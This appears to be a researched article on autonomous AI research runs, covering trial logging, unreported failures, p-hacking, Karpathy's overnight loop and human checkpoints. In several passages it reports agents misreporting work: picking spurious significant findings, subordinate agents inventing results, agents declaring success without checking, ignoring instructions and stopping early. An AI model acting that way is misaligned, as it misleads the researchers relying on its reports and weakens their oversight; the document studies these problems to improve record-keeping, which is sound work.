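# Complete-and-report-once workflows for autonomous AI research: logging failures and the risk of unreported work

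## Autonomous research runs and the problem of unpublished failures

In an autonomous research run, an AI system plans, carries out and interprets experiments for hours or days with little human supervision, then reports its findings to a person. Most such systems work on machine learning itself, as Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) noted in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*. Machine learning experiments consist entirely of code, which makes them easy to hand over. Other fields are following. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, cite an early 2026 survey in which 39% of economists said they regularly used AI agents that write and run code.

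Much of what an autonomous research run tries does not work, but the person reading the report mostly sees what did. A score is much weaker evidence if it was the best of a hundred experiments than if it came from the only one run, and a reader who sees only that score cannot tell which is the case.

### An overnight run

Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026) is a small set-up for running AI experiments overnight. A person writes instructions in a text file, and an AI system edits a script that trains a small language model. The system runs the training for five minutes, checks whether the score improved, keeps or discards the edit, and starts again. It completes about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 in a night. In the morning the person finds a log of the experiments and, with luck, a better model.

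An *agent* here is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps, running code and using tools. A language model by itself only produces text, so it needs a *harness*, which is software that runs the model's commands, returns their output, keeps its files and restarts it when it stops. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, points out that any test of "an agent" measures the harness and the model together. Record-keeping also depends on both. A harness that automatically saves the output of every experiment will preserve the failures, whatever the model writes about them.

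The *run* is the whole night's work, from the first instruction to the final report, even if the harness restarts the model several times along the way. A *trial* is one experiment within it, in this case five minutes of training with one version of the script. (Anthropic uses "trial" differently, for one attempt at a test task.)

A trial produces a *negative result* when the training finishes properly but the score does not support the idea. A *null result* is a negative result in which no effect stands out from chance. A trial whose script crashes produces neither, because it does not show whether the idea was any good.

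*Autonomous Research Project Management as an Agent Skill* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes an autonomous research run that lasted 13 hours and 52 minutes on a single Apple processor. The main agent delegated work to other agents in 74 separate sessions, and people stepped in four times. The agents developed a fast method for reconstructing maps of sea-surface temperature, then tested whether it could also forecast. They decided before the test that the method would succeed only if it beat three simple forecasts by a statistically significant margin.

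The forecasting method failed at all four time horizons. At twelve months its typical error was 0.923, against 0.773 for a forecast that repeats the long-run average, which is a negative result. At six months it did better than a forecast of no change (0.796 against 0.907), but the difference could easily have been chance, so this was a null result. The agents also fixed an indexing bug in their statistical code during the run. The bug was a failure too, but it carried no information about forecasting. The final paper put the word "refuted" in the heading of the forecasting section.

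### What a run leaves behind

The fullest record of a run is the *trace*, which contains everything the agent wrote, every command it ran and everything it got back. Traces are long and tedious. Developers read them when something breaks and auditors when they have a reason to, but the person who asked for the research usually does not.

The *trial log* is much shorter, a file or database with an entry for each trial, whatever the outcome. For the overnight run, a useful entry would give the edit, the score and whether the agent kept the change. The person who started the run may skim the log in the morning, but the agent itself often reads it most regularly, to check what it has already tried. For runs that last days, Anthropic's *Long-Running Claude for Scientific Research* (2026) recommends a looser progress file that serves as lab notes from one session to the next. This file can include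 failed approaches and why they failed, but it need not have an entry for every trial.

People read the *final report*, which may be a message of a few lines or a full scientific paper. According to Luo and colleagues, even reviewers for journals and conferences mainly evaluate the finished paper and only occasionally the code.

These records may disagree. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that finishes by saying it has booked a flight, when success depends on whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. A research report can likewise contain a claim of improvement that no saved output supports. The trace also needs care because it mixes the output of training scripts, which is evidence about the trial, with the agent's unverified remarks about how the trial went.

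*Complete-and-report-once* is the practice of finishing all the work of a run before sending people a single report. The agent or harness can still keep full records during the run. This is easy to miss because, from the outside, a run that sends no messages looks like one that keeps no notes.

People intervened in the run that Chen and colleagues describe, so it was not fully autonomous, but its records show that logging work is separate from reporting it. The system kept its plans, tasks and results in plain text files, with a comment history that later steps could add to but were not meant to rewrite. Someone could have ignored the project all night and still reconstructed its course the next day. A reader would be worse off with an agent that sent hourly updates but saved nothing. Anthropic advises that an agent update its progress file continuously and save its code after every meaningful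 piece of work, even when a person checks in only occasionally.

### The file drawer, p-hacking and preregistration

Scientists worried about unreported failures long before they had AI agents. The psychologist Rosenthal (1979) gave the classic statement of the problem in *The "file drawer problem" and tolerance for null results*. He wrote that for any area of research, one cannot tell how many studies people have carried out but never reported. In the extreme case, journals contain the 5% of studies that found an effect by chance, while the other 95% sit in drawers at the lab.

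The 5% comes from a convention about the *p-value*, which is the probability of seeing a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real effect. Researchers in many fields call a result "significant" if its p-value is below 0.05. If they study an effect that does not exist, about one study in twenty will still pass this test. Each of those studies could be honest, but if only they were published, every finding in the literature would be wrong. Rosenthal could not see the unpublished studies, but he offered a way to calculate how many unpublished null results it would take to overturn a published conclusion.

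Unlike the file drawer, which hides whole studies, *p-hacking* takes place within a single study. *Big little lies* (Stefan and Schönbrodt, 2023) defines it broadly as anything a researcher does to turn a non-significant p-value into a significant one, such as leaving out awkward data points or switching to another outcome measure. Researchers can do this in good faith, because several analyses of the same data may be defensible and people are good at finding reasons afterwards for the one that worked. In simulations with no real effect, testing up to ten unrelated outcomes and reporting a significant one raised the rate of false findings from 5% to roughly 40%.

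It is less clear how much damage this does in practice. Head, Holman and colleagues (2015), in *The Extent and Consequences of P-Hacking in Science*, searched the text of published papers and found signs of p-hacking throughout science. They also judged its effect to be weak compared with the real effects under study, and probably too small to change the conclusions of most meta-analyses. These findings are somewhat reassuring, but they concern p-hacking by people, who work more slowly than autonomous systems.

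Machine-learning papers often compare scores without any p-value. Their equivalent of p-hacking is *post-hoc selection*, choosing which trial to report after seeing the outcomes.

The usual remedy in human science is *preregistration*. Researchers record their hypotheses and planned analyses in a time-stamped document before they collect or analyse the data. *Open and reproducible science practices in psychoneuroendocrinology* explains that this lets readers tell planned tests from later ideas. The practice began with clinical trials, and *A call for preregistration of in vitro research* notes that some countries, including the United States, require it for eligible trials. Preregistration only loosely constrains researchers. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* cites a study of 16 preregistered psychology papers that often departed from their plans.

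The success rule in the sea-temperature run was a machine-written preregistration of this kind. Such a plan is useful only if the agent cannot rewrite it undetected once the results are in.

### Seeds and test sets

Training a model involves chance, because the computer sets the model's starting values and shuffles the training examples at random. A single number, the *seed*, determines these random choices. Changing only the seed will usually change the final score a little.

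It is useful to know how much a score varies between repeated runs before claiming an improvement. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a project that had been comparing training recipes as if repeating one would give exactly the same score. When its researchers reran the same recipe with different seeds, the results spread about twice as widely as the usual error bar suggested. They compare this to measuring one object twice to find out how precise the ruler is. They had been reporting differences too small for their measurements to resolve.

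An agent that keeps every edit with a slightly better score will keep some that scored better only by chance. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes an agent system that first measures how much scores vary between random seeds. It accepts an improvement only if the gain is at least twice that noise and the result meets a safety condition on every seed it checks. The extra seeds take computing time, which is a reason to skip them in an overnight run meant to try as many ideas as possible.

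The other safeguard is the *test set*. Researchers normally divide their data into a part for training the model, a validation part for comparing versions of it, and a test part for measuring the version they choose. Luo and colleagues give a strict rule that researchers should keep the test set apart and use it once, at the end. If someone tries a hundred versions on the test set and reports the best, part of that version's lead will come from a good fit to those particular examples and will disappear on new ones.

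Karpathy's loop scores each edit on validation data, which is the right data for choosing between edits. By morning, the loop has used that score to make about a hundred decisions. The score still helps to rank the edits, but a fair estimate of the final model's quality would need data that wasn't used to choose them.

### What automation changes

The first change is in the number of experiments. Kahn (2026), in *'The Karpathy Loop'*, reported that one agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Applied together to a larger model, the 20 changes sped up training by 11%. That is better evidence than the original 20 scores, because the agent did not use the larger model to select the changes. Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, ran the same kind of loop overnight on company data and reported a 19% gain after 37 experiments. Both accounts at least give the total number of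 trials, without which the 19% gain would have sounded more impressive but been less informative.

Older estimates of p-hacking assume that people get tired or run out of ideas. Stefan and Schönbrodt chose what counted as plausible in their simulations by assuming that researchers do *not* automate the search, for instance by having a script work through one variable after another. An agent can run such a search quickly. *ACORN* (2026), a proposal for how scientists should report their use of AI, warns that the speed of agents gives researchers more freedom to pick among analyses. Researchers also have an incentive to do so. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) observes that agents make publishable results much easier to produce, while scientific publishing still rewards novel or significant findings and neglects null ones.

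The unpublished studies that Rosenthal described were spread across many laboratories, and a colleague could often remember a failed experiment. Automation also puts the whole process in one place. An "AI scientist" system proposes the experiments, runs them, chooses which to report and writes the paper, so the file drawer problem can now occur within a single run. In the two systems that Luo and colleagues tested, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, the internal scoring step that chose between experiments had access to test-set results.

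One advantage of using agents is that all their abandoned analyses can be on disk, provided that the harness saved them, whereas a human researcher's may exist only in memory. Unlike a human, an agent can also repeat its work with no memory of the first attempt. Gunsilius and colleagues reset agents and reran them on samples of the same data to see whether they chose an analysis more often when it happened to look good.

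Evidence on how agents behave is mixed so far. Gunsilius and colleagues gave agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 88% of the time, while a single test fixed in advance would have done so about 5% of the time. People do make requests like this one, but it practically invited the agents to search for a significant result, so these figures are weak evidence of how an agent with narrower instructions would behave.

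*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) found no hidden or misrepresented experiments in two case studies, although 7 of 11 people had expected p-hacking or cherry-picking. Its researchers checked by reading the raw exchanges with the model and all the code the agents had committed. The agents started with more marketable claims but gave them up in favour of negative results. Two papers are a small sample, and some collaborators objected that the agents had settled on a negative answer too early, which is also a distortion.

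The two findings are compatible, because an agent can select results without concealing anything. Gunsilius and colleagues imagine an agent studying the minimum wage that looks at teenagers and adults, sees a larger effect among teenagers, and reports on them. It describes its analysis accurately and calculates correctly. The p-value is still misleading, because the agent used the same data to choose the question and to answer it. Specifying the analysis in the instructions would prevent this, but would remove the flexibility that makes agents attractive to researchers.

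## Working to the end and reporting once

Like a chatbot, an agent running experiments tends to stop and wait for the user. It finishes a piece of work, summarises it and asks whether to go on. If the user is asleep, the agent can sit idle for the rest of the night. A complete-and-report-once run therefore needs something to keep the agent going, such as a rule in its instructions or a harness that restarts it.

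### The autoresearch loop

Karpathy's *autoresearch*, released in March 2026, relies on instructions. VentureBeat quoted his goal as research progress "indefinitely and without any of your own involvement". The project has three files. `prepare.py` handles the data and scoring, and the agent may not change it. `train.py` holds the model and training procedure in about 630 lines, all of which the agent may change. `program.md` holds the person's instructions in plain English.

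Each trial goes as follows:

1. The agent reads the best version of `train.py` so far and thinks of a change, drawing on what the language model knows about deep learning.
2. It edits the file and *commits* the edit, which means saving a snapshot that it can return to later.
3. It runs the script for the fixed five minutes.
4. It reads the validation score and adds a line to a results file.
5. If the score improved, the edit stays and becomes the new starting point. Otherwise the agent reverts to the previous version.
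6. It starts again at the first step without asking anyone.

The time limit makes the scores comparable, but it also affects what the agent finds. In one run that the website Garry's List reproduced, the agent kept 15 changes out of 83 experiments. The first change it kept halved the batch, which is the amount of text the model processes before each adjustment to its weights, so more adjustments fitted into the five minutes. The site describes the rejected changes as "correctly discarded", but one short trial of each could not establish that.

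The fifth step leaves the agent some discretion, and nobody reviews its judgements as it makes them. According to Verdent's guide to the project, a tiny improvement is not worth keeping if it adds ugly complexity, but a change that deletes code without losing performance always is.

The sixth step follows a rule written in capitals in `program.md`, "NEVER STOP". Once the loop has begun, the instruction is "do NOT pause to ask the human if you should continue", because "the human might be asleep". As quoted, the rule sets no end to the run, so the loop continues until the budget runs out or the person stops it.

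An agent can follow this rule because the set-up leaves it little to ask about. The analyst Janakiram MSV, cited by Fortune (2026), identified the main components as a single file to modify, a single metric that the agent can test objectively and a fixed time limit for each experiment. The agent therefore knows which code it may change, how to judge a result and how long to run each experiment, but most research questions are not as clearly defined.

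### Restarting an agent that stops early

Models do not always keep going when told to. *Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026), Anthropic's guide to multi-day runs, describes "agentic laziness", in which a model given a long task with many parts sometimes finds an excuse to stop before the end. In the guide's example, the agent says it is getting late and suggests continuing tomorrow.

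His remedy is a *Ralph loop*, which sends the agent back to work whenever it claims to have finished. Geoff Huntley, a software engineer, devised the technique and named it after Ralph Wiggum, a character in *The Simpsons* who is not very bright but keeps going. Huntley, as quoted by Future AGI, wrote that "In its purest form, Ralph is a Bash loop," meaning a short script that runs the same command repeatedly. According to DreamHost's *The Ralph Wiggum Loop, From First Principles*, he showed it to about 15 engineers in June 2025 and livestreamed an agent writing code overnight while he slept.

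In *A Brief History of Ralph*, Dex (2026) dates the technique's wider popularity to the last weeks of 2025. By then there were two versions. Huntley's script starts a new session with the same instructions each time one ends. Anthropic's version uses a *stop hook*, code that runs when the agent tries to finish and returns it to the task.

Mishra-Sharma used Claude to rewrite a program that predicts the properties of the Big Bang's afterglow. The new version was meant to match CLASS, an established program, to within 0.1%. His sample command has the agent work until it reaches that accuracy across the whole range of settings. The command allows up to 20 rounds and ends early only if the agent writes "DONE".

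This loop checks for the word "DONE" without checking accuracy, so an agent that wrongly believes it has succeeded can still end it. That was a real risk in this project, because for a while the agent tested its code at only one setting of the cosmological parameters. After a few days the new program agreed with CLASS to within 1% on its outputs, but it was still not accurate enough in some regimes. A stricter harness would itself compare the program with CLASS before letting the agent stop.

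A long run also has to survive crashes. *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that diagnoses a failed experiment, attempts a repair and runs it again. If the whole approach looks flawed, the system records the failure and goes back to forming hypotheses. It completed papers on all 10 topics with the repair mechanism, but on only 6 without it, even with three attempts at each.

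### Why people leave agents alone

The main reason to report only once is to save human attention. If the agent in Karpathy's loop sought approval for each trial, it would interrupt someone every five minutes, and the run would go no faster than the replies. In an interview quoted in *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained*, Karpathy said the goal was to "remove yourself as the bottleneck". Mishra-Sharma checked on his agent from his phone while queuing for coffee. He thinks occasional oversight suits well-defined tasks with clear success criteria, and his own task could be checked against CLASS.

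Early results are also often wrong. In one of the six-day runs in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, repeating the experiment on a second model seemed to reverse the main finding, until the agent rechecked the statistics and found an error. The project's logs also recorded five cases of a subordinate agent inventing or misrepresenting a result, all of which the main agent caught before the final draft. Someone receiving hourly updates might have mistaken some of these errors for findings.

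Someone who watches the scores arrive can stop the run when they look good, which is another form of post-hoc selection. Reporting only once, at a fixed time, prevents this.

### An evaluation bug at trial 12

Waiting until the end to report lets errors spread. Google Research's *Science One Framework* starts from the problem that autonomous systems work iteratively, so a mistake at any stage grows as later stages build on it.

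Suppose an agent writes its own scoring code and introduces a bug at trial 12 of 100. If nobody looks until the final report, the bug spoils 89 trials, or nearly seven and a half hours of computing at five minutes per trial. If someone reviews the work after every tenth trial, they can find the bug after trial 20, when it has spoiled 9 trials.

If a bug is equally likely to enter at any trial and reviews come every *m* trials, the bug spoils (*m* + 1)/2 trials on average. The average is 5.5 trials with a review every ten trials and 50.5 with one report after a hundred. Reviewing every ten trials requires ten reviews instead of one, 50 minutes apart through the night.

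These figures assume that the reviewer always catches the bug at the first opportunity. If each review has only a 50% chance of catching it, the bug from trial 12 spoils about 19 trials on average, which is more than 9 but still far fewer than 89.

In a keep-or-revert loop, a scoring bug does more damage than the number of spoiled trials suggests. Each trial starts from the last edit the agent kept, and after trial 12 the agent is choosing edits by a faulty score. Someone therefore has to fix the bug and also return to the script as it stood after trial 11. Karpathy's ban on editing `prepare.py` protects against this problem, as long as the agent obeys it.

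Liu and colleagues report that their system, working without supervision, compared eight ways of splitting a small dataset to estimate how well a model would perform on new data. All eight showed exactly zero bias, which made the comparison meaningless, but the system still wrote a paper that looked complete.

The system automatically checked that every number in the paper matched a logged measurement. The paper passed because its eight identical zeros were real measurements, although a person could have spotted them in a few seconds. The coding instructions also called for a small pilot run to catch conditions that all scored the same, but the fault still got through. When people guided the same project, they asked the system to check whether the methods gave different results, and it produced a usable comparison.

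### Human checkpoints

Some systems stop at fixed points so that a person can check their work. Carl, from the Autoscience Institute, and Zochi, from Intology, produced papers that passed peer review in 2025. Luo and colleagues report that people had to verify each system's output before the experiments, before the write-up and after the write-up.

People gave Carl a "continue" or "stop" signal at certain stages to avoid wasting computing time. AI News (2025) reported that these signals did not influence the specifics of the research. The Autoscience team also reviewed every line of code and reran the experiments before submission. Three of Carl's four papers passed double-blind review, according to Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026).

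Accounts differ on how much people supervised Zochi. Scientific American mentions that people verified its results before submission and communicated with the reviewers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* likewise describes the human work as preparing the manuscript, reviewing it internally and replying to reviewers, which suggests less supervision during the research than Luo and colleagues report.

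Checkpoints of this kind would do little about a bug at trial 12, because they fall between stages and all 100 trials belong to the same stage. A reviewer at the end of the experiments would still find 89 spoiled trials, but would find them before the results reached a paper.

Liu and colleagues compared levels of supervision by running their system on the same ten machine-learning topics at each level. They scored the resulting papers from 1 to 10 and counted 5 or more as an acceptance.

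| When people stepped in | Interventions | Valid papers | Mean score | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 8 | 4.03 | 2 of 8 |
| At three fixed checkpoints | 3 | 10 | 5.03 | 5 of 10 |
| At six chosen decisions | 6 | 8 | 7.27 | 7 of 8 |
| At the end of every phase | 8 | 7 | 4.86 | 3 of 7 |
| At every step | 23 | 10 | 5.19 | 5 of 10 |

Approving every step worked about as well as three checkpoints and took far more effort. Liu and colleagues think approvals at unimportant steps added noise without information. Six well-placed interventions did much better than either.

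The comparison is small, and its best score reflects people's contributions as well as their checking, because they helped devise hypotheses and write the paper at the six chosen decisions. Liu and colleagues also give two different counts of interventions for this arrangement, 6 in one place and 19 in another.

They also tried early and late intervention separately. Early on, people could fix an unworkable plan, and in one case they cut an experiment from 240 combinations of conditions to 60. Late intervention kept the claims in line with the measurements, but only 6 of the 10 topics yielded a valid paper, because a reviewer at that stage cannot supply evidence that the experiments never produced. Nor can a person who receives a single final report, however carefully they read it.

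AutoResearchClaw can also pause when it estimates that its uncertainty is high, and it pauses more often at stages where the person has overruled it before. This saves the person's attention, but it seems a poor defence against silent errors, because an undetected bug would not necessarily raise the system's uncertainty estimate.

Other researchers have removed the checkpoints altogether. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a coding agent that chose its own questions and completed five papers without human research input. AI reviewers rated the papers as favourable or borderline for a workshop but below the standard of a main conference, and judged their novelty to be low. The researchers did not calibrate these ratings against human decisions, so it is hard to know how reliable they are.

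### Six days without direction

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues used a method they call *shadow evaluation*. They gave an agent the central question of a strong paper that was not yet public, then asked the researchers who wrote it to grade the agent's result like a conference submission. The agent could not look up the answer, and the graders had spent months on the question.

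The team did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about whether changes to a language model's weights could be used to measure and control its personality traits. The other required a detector that, without access to the correct answers, would raise an alarm when a model for tabular data became less accurate on new data.

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in a harness called OpenClaw. The agent had $3,000 of credit for the language model, further credit for computing, access to the web and five days to work. The team later fixed a bug in the harness, extended the time to six days and asked for a more readable draft, but gave no advice on the research.

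The authors rejected both papers, scoring the personality paper 2 and the detector paper 1 on a scale of 1 to 6. The agents could handle the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments without help, and one diagnosed and fixed four rented machines that kept crashing. The reviewers objected to the choice of data and experiments, and to conclusions that did not follow. In the detector paper, the agent tried a few signals without success and concluded that no signal of that kind could work.

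Both runs went wrong early. The personality agent planned 42 hours of exploration, but it settled on its first method after five hours, having seen some positive results. The detector agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours. With more than 100 hours left, it wrote a paper about the negative result instead of trying a fundamentally new approach. David Africa, one of the graders, observed that the personality agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". Either agent could have started again by handing the problem to a fresh agent with no memory of the failed attempts, but they rarely did.

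Each agent could send its draft to an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper. In fifteen rounds of revision, this reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of rethinking the research. A progress report to a person would have been useful mainly because that person could have told the agent to start over.

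Both agents left more than half of their model credit unspent. One declared the project finished seven hours before the deadline, just after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents are bad at estimating how much they can do in an hour because they learned from text written by people, who work far more slowly.

The agents also drifted from their instructions. They acknowledged the rules on exploration time early in the run but later ignored them. Only one used its single credit for a paid reviewing service. Both papers ran onto a tenth page, over the nine-page limit, which alone would have led NeurIPS to reject them without review. The agents probably drifted because a model can attend to only so much text at once. During a long run, the harness condenses the earlier material, and instructions can be weakened or lost.

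To test whether the harness was the cause, the team repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, and added a relaunch loop. Whenever the agent stopped with budget left, another model reviewed the draft and the loop restarted the agent with that review.

The agent now spent its entire $3,000, but it took just over two days and had nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money trying out ideas. It had little left when it began to test one at a larger scale, and it wrote the paper on the last few hundred dollars. It found a real dataset, whereas the earlier agent had relied mostly on artificial ones. Otherwise the work had much the same faults as before. The experiments were too small to settle the question, and the paper contributed nothing new. The relaunch loop had fixed the early stopping but had not improved the agent's judgement.

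Two research questions are too few to show how often unsupervised runs fail. These questions needed new ideas, so the results may not carry over to a task like Karpathy's, where every trial ends in a score. The same group had earlier seen a similar agent build and release an iPhone app by itself. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The agents had to produce a paper and could not report that they had nothing worth publishing, which may have pushed the detector agent towards its negative result. Both language models are older than the ones that Gunsilius and colleagues tested.

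The study also had no supervised runs for comparison, so we don't know whether a short conversation at hour 14 would have saved the detector project. It might not have, since the agent had already ignored plenty of good advice from its AI reviewers. A useful follow-up would give several agents the same question and let half of them speak to one of the paper's authors at the end of the first day.

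## What is recorded of each trial, and what is lost

Someone who joins a run at hour 14, or reads about it a month later, depends on what the agent and the harness have saved. In Karpathy's loop, the main record is `results.tsv`, a file where the agent adds a line after each trial.

### The results.tsv file

`results.tsv` is a table with five columns: the commit identifier, the score, the memory used in gigabytes, a status ("keep", "discard" or "crash") and a one-line description of the edit.

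*Negative Result Repository*, a proposal for learning more from failed experiments, reproduces three lines from a session with autoresearch-lite, a variant of Karpathy's loop. The agent was trying to improve a CNN, a kind of neural network often used to recognise images. The table gives the three lines, with accuracy scores rounded and descriptions slightly reworded.

| Commit | Score | Memory | Status | Description |
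|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61b4eb4 | 0.6931 | 1.1 | discard | Raise the learning rate (0.01 to 0.1) |
| 1a88964 | 0.4447 | 1.1 | discard | Use AdamW instead of SGD |
| 72ce38e | 0.0000 | 0.0 | crash | Add residual connections |

The *learning rate* in the first line controls how far each training step moves the model's weights. The line gives the new accuracy but not the accuracy it had to beat. The proposal's author worked out that the score had fallen by 0.016, but a reader can't tell whether that drop is more than chance, because the file has no column for the seed or for the usual spread between runs. The description also covers only the setting that changed, and the other settings depend on every edit the agent had kept so far. For example, trial 7 had raised the number of passes through the training data from 10 to 15, and every later line depends on that change without stating it.

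In the second line, accuracy collapsed, falling by 0.265. SGD and AdamW are two procedures for adjusting a model's weights, and AdamW usually needs a much lower learning rate. The line doesn't record whether the agent changed the learning rate when it switched procedures. If it didn't, the trial showed only that the new procedure works badly at the old rate.

The third line contains no evidence about residual connections (shortcuts that let data skip layers of a network). Both zeros are placeholders. In Karpathy's original version a lower score is better, so a program that ignored the status column would treat a zero like this as a perfect result.

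Of the 21 trials in that session, 18 failed. The author sorted them into 11 with no improvement, 3 that were much worse, 2 that came very close and 2 crashes, one caused by the code and the other by the infrastructure. The description column was the hardest to process because a program had to extract each change from ordinary English. "Reduce weight decay from 1e-4 to 5e-5" is easy to parse, but "add a fourth convolutional block" makes sense only to someone who knows what the model looked like at the time. The author would like autonomous research systems to use a standard machine-readable format.

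### Five ways for a trial to fail

A log with only "discard" and "crash" for failures merges outcomes that call for different responses:

- A *crash* ends without a usable score, because of a fault in the code or the machine.
- An *invalid trial* produces a score but does not test the idea, for instance because the edit contains a bug.
- A *clear negative* tests the idea properly, and the result is worse by more than chance would explain.
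- A *null result* shows no effect beyond chance. It counts against the idea only if the trial was precise enough to have detected a useful effect.
- An *inconclusive* trial shows no effect beyond chance either, but it was too noisy to have detected one.

A log that doesn't separate crashes from negative results can lead to bad advice. The prototype in *Negative Result Repository* rates proposed experiments by their resemblance to past failures. It gave residual connections a 0% chance of success and the advice "avoid" because the earlier attempt had crashed. The author calls this recommendation correct, but a crash is a reason to fix the code and try again.

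Invalid trials are harder to spot because their log entries look normal. *The Life of a Negative Result* discusses long runs by the company Prime Intellect, in which 18 models tried to train a network in as few steps as possible. Grok 4.5 twice rejected a change called row normalisation, both times because of a scaling bug it had introduced.

*Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation* (Wong, 2026) reports a subtler case, in which the agent kept editing settings that had no effect. Some of the experiments used a fast mode that took the batch size and several other settings from outside the training script, but the agent changed them inside the script. Each of these trials ran properly and got a score, and most ended up as ordinary discards. Someone reading the log could easily conclude that batch size doesn't matter.

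Wong's own log covers 1,445 trials on six machine-learning tasks and separates process failures from disappointing results. Of these trials, 662 were discards, which finished but did not beat the best score. Another 547 failed before producing a valid score: 242 hit an error while running, 220 had a faulty proposal and 85 used settings outside the permitted range. An operator should look into the failures, whereas discards are a normal part of exploration.

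The log gives all the discards the same label, "degraded metric". One of them scored 0.7738 against a previous best of 0.7747. When Wong trained the starting version with five different seeds, the scores ranged from 0.771 to 0.811. The gap of less than 0.001 is much smaller than that spread, so the trial was inconclusive.

*AutoScientists* (2026) describes a system with a separate category, "near-miss", for small gains that a second run does not confirm. The system estimates the standard deviation between runs of identical code and accepts any gain of more than twice that amount. If the gain is smaller, it repeats the trial with a new seed and accepts the edit only if both runs beat the current best. The rule is lopsided because an edit that scores slightly below the best gets no second run, even though bad luck could explain the gap just as well.

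### A fuller log entry

The dropout trial below scored 0.7738, and its public record is unusually good. The task was to separate weak detector signals from noise. *Dropout* randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that the network fits the training data less closely.

| Field | Entry for this trial |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | A small amount of dropout will raise the validation score. |
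| Code version | The script as trial 1 left it, plus a saved file with the dropout edit and a fingerprint of that file. |
| Configuration | Fast mode: 1,000 signal and 1,000 noise recordings, batches of 64, three passes through the data. |
| Seed | Missing. |
| Raw output | A path to the training output on the machine that ran the trial. |
| Outcome | Inconclusive: 0.7738, against a best of 0.7747. |
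| Suspected cause | Chance. Five seeds of the starting version ranged from 0.771 to 0.811. |
| Conditions | One run in fast mode, with lower weight decay. Untested in full training. |

Wong's log records the proposal, the edit, the path and the score. The training mode and the spread between seeds come from the paper, and nobody could have filled in the last three fields without them. The log does not record the seed, which is in the training output. The public release omits that output, so outside readers cannot open the file that the path points to.

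The suspected cause needs its own field because it is a guess. *The Life of a Negative Result* lists four reasons for a worse score, all of which look the same on a graph: the idea is wrong, the code has a bug, noise has hidden the effect, or the other settings don't suit the change. *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch* (2026) stores the experiment, the finding and the decision as separate entries, so a later reader can accept the measurement but reject the agent's decision to abandon the idea. *StatefulDiscovery* (2026) lists limitations in each entry and allows "inconclusive" as a status.

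The conditions matter because a failure applies only to the set-up in which it happened. In one of the Prime Intellect runs, Claude Opus 5 retried an early edit that had seemed useless. The rest of the training recipe had changed since, and this time the edit produced a record result. A log entry that read only "didn't work" would have discouraged the second attempt.

Writing part of the entry before the trial also helps. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes a ten-week project in which one agent submitted about 150 training jobs. Before each job, the agent wrote down its reasons for the change, any relevant research, the exact edit and the computing budget. Afterwards it added the score, the difference from the best version and a short interpretation. The part written beforehand would survive even if the job never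 finished, and it also serves as a small preregistration.

### How records disappear

Failures are most easily lost when they are never logged. Wong ran a loop on two tasks that logged only trials with a valid score. On one task, all 30 trials failed, so the log was empty, as if no trials had been run. On the other, 13 of 20 trials left no entry. In total, 43 of the 50 trials were missing, but this is not an estimate of what a typical loop loses, because Wong deliberately turned off failure logging and chose the tasks to cover a range of failure rates.

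A job that runs out of memory or whose machine restarts cannot write its own log entry. Wong's harness therefore creates a file before each trial and deletes it once the entry is in the log. If the harness finds a leftover file when it next starts, it stops until someone records the interrupted trial as a failure. One of the 1,445 entries came from this procedure.

Code from failed trials is easy to lose because Karpathy's loop reverts it with `git reset`. The failed edit still exists as a commit, but no branch leads to it. According to the manual for Git, the program that stores these commits, Git by default drops its last pointer to such a commit after 30 days. An automatic clean-up, which Git runs from time to time, can then delete the commit's contents if they are more than two weeks old. The code of a failed trial therefore usually survives for about a month on the original machine,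 after which a commit identifier like 61b4eb4 can no longer be used to find it. A user can change both limits to "never".

Karpathy instructs the agent to leave `results.tsv` out of Git so that the log survives when the agent reverts its code. But anyone who clones the repository then gets the successful edits without the list of failures. The loop in *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) avoids both problems by never removing a commit. Every attempt stays on the branch with its script and scores, including those that crashed or that the agent discarded.

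Earlier output is lost when every trial writes to the same file. The training command in one of Wong's sample configurations sends its output to `run.log`, so each trial overwrites the previous trial's output unless the harness copies it first. Overwriting does little harm when the new file contains everything in the old one. AIDE, an agent that writes and tests machine-learning code, overwrites its saved file with its whole history after every step, so a crash loses only the step in progress.

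Other details, such as an error message or a reason for rejecting an idea, exist only in the model's context window, the text it is currently working from. Like instructions, they can be lost when the harness condenses that text. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have agents produce machine-learning papers. Three of the attempts failed, and the paper lists the loss of memory and context among six recurring problems. Writing the details to a trial log, or to the progress files that agents reread, prevents this loss, as does saving the full trace before the harness condenses anything.

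Many agents also work in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that often lasts only as long as the run. Deleting it removes every log, script and output file that nobody has copied elsewhere, so even a complete trial log can be lost.

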